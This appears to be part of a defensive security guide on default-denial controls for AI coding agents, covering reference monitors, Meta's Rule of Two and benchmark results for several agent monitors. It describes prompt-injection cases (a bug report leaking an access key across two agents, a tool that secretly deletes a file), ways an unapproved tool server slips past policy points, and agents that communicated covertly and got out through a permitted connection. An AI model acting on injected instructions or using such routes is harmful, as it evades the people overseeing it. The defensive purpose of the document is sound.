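| The agent gets its first sub-agent | Yes | Nobody has assessed delegation |
| The agent gets another sub-agent with the same model, inputs and limits | No | The earlier analysis still applies |
| The company turns off a command log to save space | Yes | A record disappears |
| A tool's description changes | Yes | The supplier's new text enters the prompt |

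Tool descriptions are the most likely source of alert fatigue, because suppliers change them often and usually for innocent reasons. The reviewer should see only the changed words, and the company can reduce alerts by removing unused tools.

The reviewer only has to update the parts of the threat model that a change affects. For the first sub-agent, that means answering the five audit questions for the new surface and rechecking the earlier answers it affects, such as who can influence the shell. Changes that only reduce authority need no approval, so an urgent fix that withdraws a leaked credential can go out immediately.

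The agent must not be able to approve its own changes. The example agent can edit project files, so if the record were stored with them, the agent could widen its authority and update the record in the same pull request. The pipeline should read the rule and the last approved record from a place where the agent cannot write. The agent's test results may help a reviewer judge whether a change works, but they are not enough to justify giving the agent more authority.

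## Refusing whatever the threat model does not list

An audit depends on a list of what the agent can use, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete. OpenAI's agents communicated through folder names on a package service, which few analysts would have listed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains that a secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, and that to prove it does, someone would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

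An alternative, called default denial, is to list only what the agent may do and have software refuse everything else. If it works, the software blocks even the surfaces that nobody considered.

### The reference monitor

The idea comes from early computers on which many people ran programs at once. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, focused mainly on legitimate users who might write programs to reach other people's classified data. Operating systems of the time had 100,000 or more instructions. Much of that code ran with unrestricted access to memory, so a flaw in any of it could give such a user control of the machine.

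Anderson's solution was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to use data, a device or another program against what its user is allowed to do. It also checks the kind of use, so permission to read a file does not let a program change it. The hardware and software that do the checking must meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with them.
- They check every program every time, including the operating system itself.
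- They are small enough for people to analyse and test.

Complete mediation, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, even during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is difficult with agents because a stranger's README can lead an agent to make a request under the developer's name.

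The other principle, fail-safe defaults, means that a program has no access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that designers of a large system will consider some objects inadequately, and that refusing access to those is safer. Mistakes are also easier to notice with this default. If a company forgets to permit a tool that its developers need, a task fails and somebody complains, whereas forgetting to forbid a dangerous tool breaks nothing and may go unnoticed.

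A reference monitor enforces permissions, but people still have to define them. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing them, acknowledges that its monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. A correct rule may also produce a bad result, for example if the monitor uses a wrong address from a directory that an attacker has taken over.

### Three policy points for the example agent

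A policy point is a place where software checks an action and can refuse it. The example agent would need three of them.

| Policy point | Where it sits | What it permits in Release 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A gateway between the harness and the tools | The file tools and the shell |
| Network traffic | A proxy outside the sandbox, with all other routes blocked | The model service and the code host |
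| Starting processes | The operating system | Listed programs, such as the package manager and the compiler |

The list of programs would be the hardest to maintain, because install scripts start programs that neither the developer nor the agent chose.

Security specialists tend to emphasise tool calls. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance from Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The guidance calls denying tool calls by default the most critical architectural pattern for agent security, and recommends Cedar and Open Policy Agent for writing and applying the access rules. It also recommends referring every high-impact action to a person, however confident the model is.

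This is expert advice, not a measurement. Programs started by a permitted shell command also bypass a gateway that checks only tool calls. Rules for a shell are harder to write, too. In an example from *Tether* (2026), a rule forbids the agent from uploading a copy of a certain file. The rule is exact when the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. With a general shell tool, the rule has to match the text of commands and can only approximate what its author intended.

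### A tool server that nobody approved

Suppose a developer installs Release 2's tool server for bug reports before anyone has added it to the three lists. The server runs on the developer's computer and contacts the bug tracker over the internet.

1. The harness tries to start the server. The operating system refuses because the program is not on its list.
2. If the server starts anyway, it tries to contact the bug tracker. The proxy refuses the unfamiliar address.
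3. If the connection succeeds, the agent tries to search the bug reports. The gateway refuses to call a tool it does not recognise.

The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) works like this gateway. It rejects unknown tools before they run and also rejects arguments that a known tool's registration does not allow. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that companies combine a gateway with a registry of approved tools. If an update gives an approved tool a new action, the company should keep that action blocked until its owner reviews it.

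However, the unapproved server could get past all three policy points.

| Policy point | How the server could get past it |
|---|---|
| Starting processes | The server is a script, and the list permits the program that runs scripts. Or the harness starts tool servers outside the sandbox, as Claude Code does |
| Network traffic | The code host also runs the bug tracker, at an address that the proxy already permits |
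| Tool calls | A broad rule permits every tool |

HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* is a guide to Amazon's gateway for agents. The gateway denies every call by default, so the guide first adds a rule that lets all authenticated users call any tool, and then forbids particular calls. With those rules, the gateway would presumably permit a new tool until somebody forbade it, which default denial is supposed to prevent.

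Only the proxy and the gateway would apply to a tool server on another company's computers, since it starts no program on the developer's machine. Refusing its tool calls would not keep its description out of the prompt, so the harness should load descriptions only from approved servers.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Default denial does not prevent approved tools from being dangerous together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple limit on combinations. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

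- A: It can process untrusted input.
- B: It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: It can change something or communicate externally.

The rule works because an attacker who wants to steal data through prompt injection needs all three properties. Meta's example is an e-mail assistant that reads a spam message and follows its instruction to forward the user's inbox. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, B by running it without private data, or C by requiring approval before it writes to anyone new. An agent that needs all three properties should have human supervision or another reliable check.

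Release 1 already has all three properties when a developer uses it on private code. It reads strangers' READMEs, can see the private project, and edits files and contacts the code host. Under Meta's rule, it should not work without supervision. Meta concedes that people may approve warnings blindly and that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent with only B and C could still delete the wrong folder.

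Software can enforce the rule during a session. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor that can take certain tools away from an agent once the agent has read untrusted input. Meta also allows an agent to change its combination mid-session if the change is one-way. For example, an agent could browse the web and then lose the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems.

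### How two compliant agents can break the rule

Suppose the example company uses one agent to investigate bugs and another to answer customers on the public bug tracker.

| | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive access | C: external effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating agent | Yes, it reads strangers' bug reports | Yes, it reads private code | No |
| Answering agent | No, it reads only messages from the company's own agents | Yes, it reads customer records | Yes, it posts public comments |
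| Both together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each agent complies with the rule when the company assesses that agent alone. A stranger then files a bug report with a hidden instruction to quote an access key from the private code. The investigating agent includes the key in its findings, and the answering agent posts them because they came from another of the company's agents.

The company mistakenly treated the investigating agent's message as trusted. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu et al., 2026) identifies this as the point where the boundary between agents fails. If the company trusted the message only as much as the least trustworthy input behind it, as the TROOPERS slides recommend, it would see that the answering agent has all three properties and needs supervision.

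Persistent memory creates the same problem over time. Meta's rule applies to each session separately, so a session that saves a hostile note and a later one that acts on it could both comply. A company therefore has to treat everything that exchanges messages or shares memory as a single system when it applies the rule, and its software has to keep the "untrusted" label on text as it moves through that system.

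### Security gained and work lost

Refusing everything unlisted can have a large downside. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Kairos*, using a monitor designed to sit outside a virtual machine that contains the whole agent. The operator writes a policy naming trusted sources, sensitive data and the parties who may receive that data. The monitor allows an action if its important details, such as the recipient of a message, come from a trusted source and the policy permits its data to go to that destination. For instance, it would allow a request to an address the user typed, but not to one the agent found in an e-mail.

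In strict mode, Kairos refuses any action the policy cannot justify. In normal mode, it holds the action and lets the agent continue working on a copy of the files. Suppose a set-up guide tells the agent to add a script that runs whenever the developer saves a version of the code. The policy is not enough to determine whether the script is harmless, so Kairos holds it. When the script later runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the connection. A second language model then reviews what happened and discards the script.

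Hempel and colleagues compared Kairos with two earlier defences, Progent and CaMeL, on AgentDojo, using an agent that ran on GPT-4.1. Progent restricts tool calls with rules that a language model writes for each task. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
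| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos, strict mode | No measurable difference from normal mode | 42.7% |
| Kairos, normal mode | 2.7% | 85.1% |

Strict mode halved the number of completed tasks without measurably improving security. The policy could justify 83% of actions in the runs without attacks, but a task usually takes several actions. If each action had an independent 17% chance of refusal, a task with four actions would finish without a refusal only 47% of the time. The second model allowed all but one of the actions that the policy had left undecided in those runs.

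The experiment did not test a real virtual machine's boundary, because AgentDojo's tools are simulated and Hempel and colleagues connected them through an adapter. They ran each configuration once, on a model from April 2025. The second model can also be fooled. On a related benchmark where the attacker rewrote its instructions to get past each defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4% against an unprotected agent.

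Muruaga's gateway had a smaller loss, 13.9 percentage points, when it refused every action that needed approval. The two experiments used different models and rules, so they do not establish a typical loss, but they suggest that the loss depends heavily on how much ordinary work the rules allow.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) provides similar evidence for coding agents. It checks the requests that programs make to the operating system. Fixed rules decide the common requests, and a language model judges whether the others are safe and necessary for the task. Across 340 attacks, it reduced the attackers' success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. When not under attack, the agent completed 72.94% of its tasks, about the same as without protection. One competing defence stopped a similar share of attacks, but the agent using it completed only about 1% of its tasks.

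In one of Joos and Pradel's attacks, a tool that claims to check code changes does so, but also deletes a system file. A list of approved tools is not enough to prevent this, because a gateway that had approved the tool would permit the call. AgentBouncer refused only the deletion, and the agent finished its task. Joos and Pradel designed the attacks themselves, so an outside team's attacks might succeed more often.

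Both systems stay useful by letting a language model decide unclear cases, even though NVIDIA's testers repeatedly defeated language models that reviewed commands. Kairos limits this risk because its second model cannot override the policy's refusals. A company could likewise set fixed refusals for the most harmful actions and let a model or a person decide the rest.

Refusals can also reduce security indirectly. If they lead a developer to switch to an unapproved agent, none of the company's policy points apply. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work may push people towards less governed tools. An SC Media article from the security company Sophos describes pilot projects that failed because their agents were too constrained, though it gives no figures.

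### Whether default denial replaces the inventory

Like any general rule, default denial means the company doesn't have to predict every program, but it works only where software enforces it. The company therefore has to show that every action reaches a policy point, including actions that take paths perhaps nobody has thought of.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy that checks every tool call. Its claim of complete mediation holds only if the agent has no other route to the tool server. Hempel and colleagues object that complete mediation by monitors of this type is an assumption about how the system is set up. The guardscope results support this objection, since a gateway for remote tool calls covered only one of the 15 paths.

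Isolation makes the claim easier to prove because it reduces the number of exits. The virtual machine in Kairos has three: the shared project folder, the network, and the terminal where the developer types. A new tool, script or background job would have to use one of them to affect anything outside the virtual machine. Jing and colleagues argue that designers should treat isolation as a basic principle, because missing separation between parts of the system is often the common cause of prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning. They base this on a survey of published attacks and defences, not a comparison of finished systems.

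A monitor that checks only the exits detects a changed file or a web request but not the tool's name or purpose, so it cannot apply every rule that a gateway could. A company therefore benefits from having both, because the gateway can apply detailed rules to tool calls and the monitor can stop actions that bypass the gateway.

A threat model also needs to cover the outbound connections that are permitted. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through a connection to a package service, which a rule refusing every unlisted destination would still have allowed. OpenAI's guide therefore tells companies to keep an inventory of approved tools and to test combinations of them.

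Supporters of default denial can reply that a few policy points are much easier to audit than a growing list of surfaces. The coverage audit of Release 3 had 40 cells, whereas applying Anderson's three conditions to three policy points gives nine questions. Two more surfaces would add ten cells to the audit but no new questions about the policy points. The auditor would only have to confirm that the new surfaces cannot bypass those points.

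This is a good argument for actions on the developer's computer, and the company can test it. Before each release, an auditor could add a harmless but unapproved tool server, program and web address, and try to use them from every surface that can act. Any attempt that succeeds reveals either a path around a policy point or a rule that permits too much. As with other general rules, the argument is weaker for remote services and persistent memory. With only a few policy points, a flaw in one also exposes every surface behind it, so the company should use some of the time it saves to test them more thoroughly.
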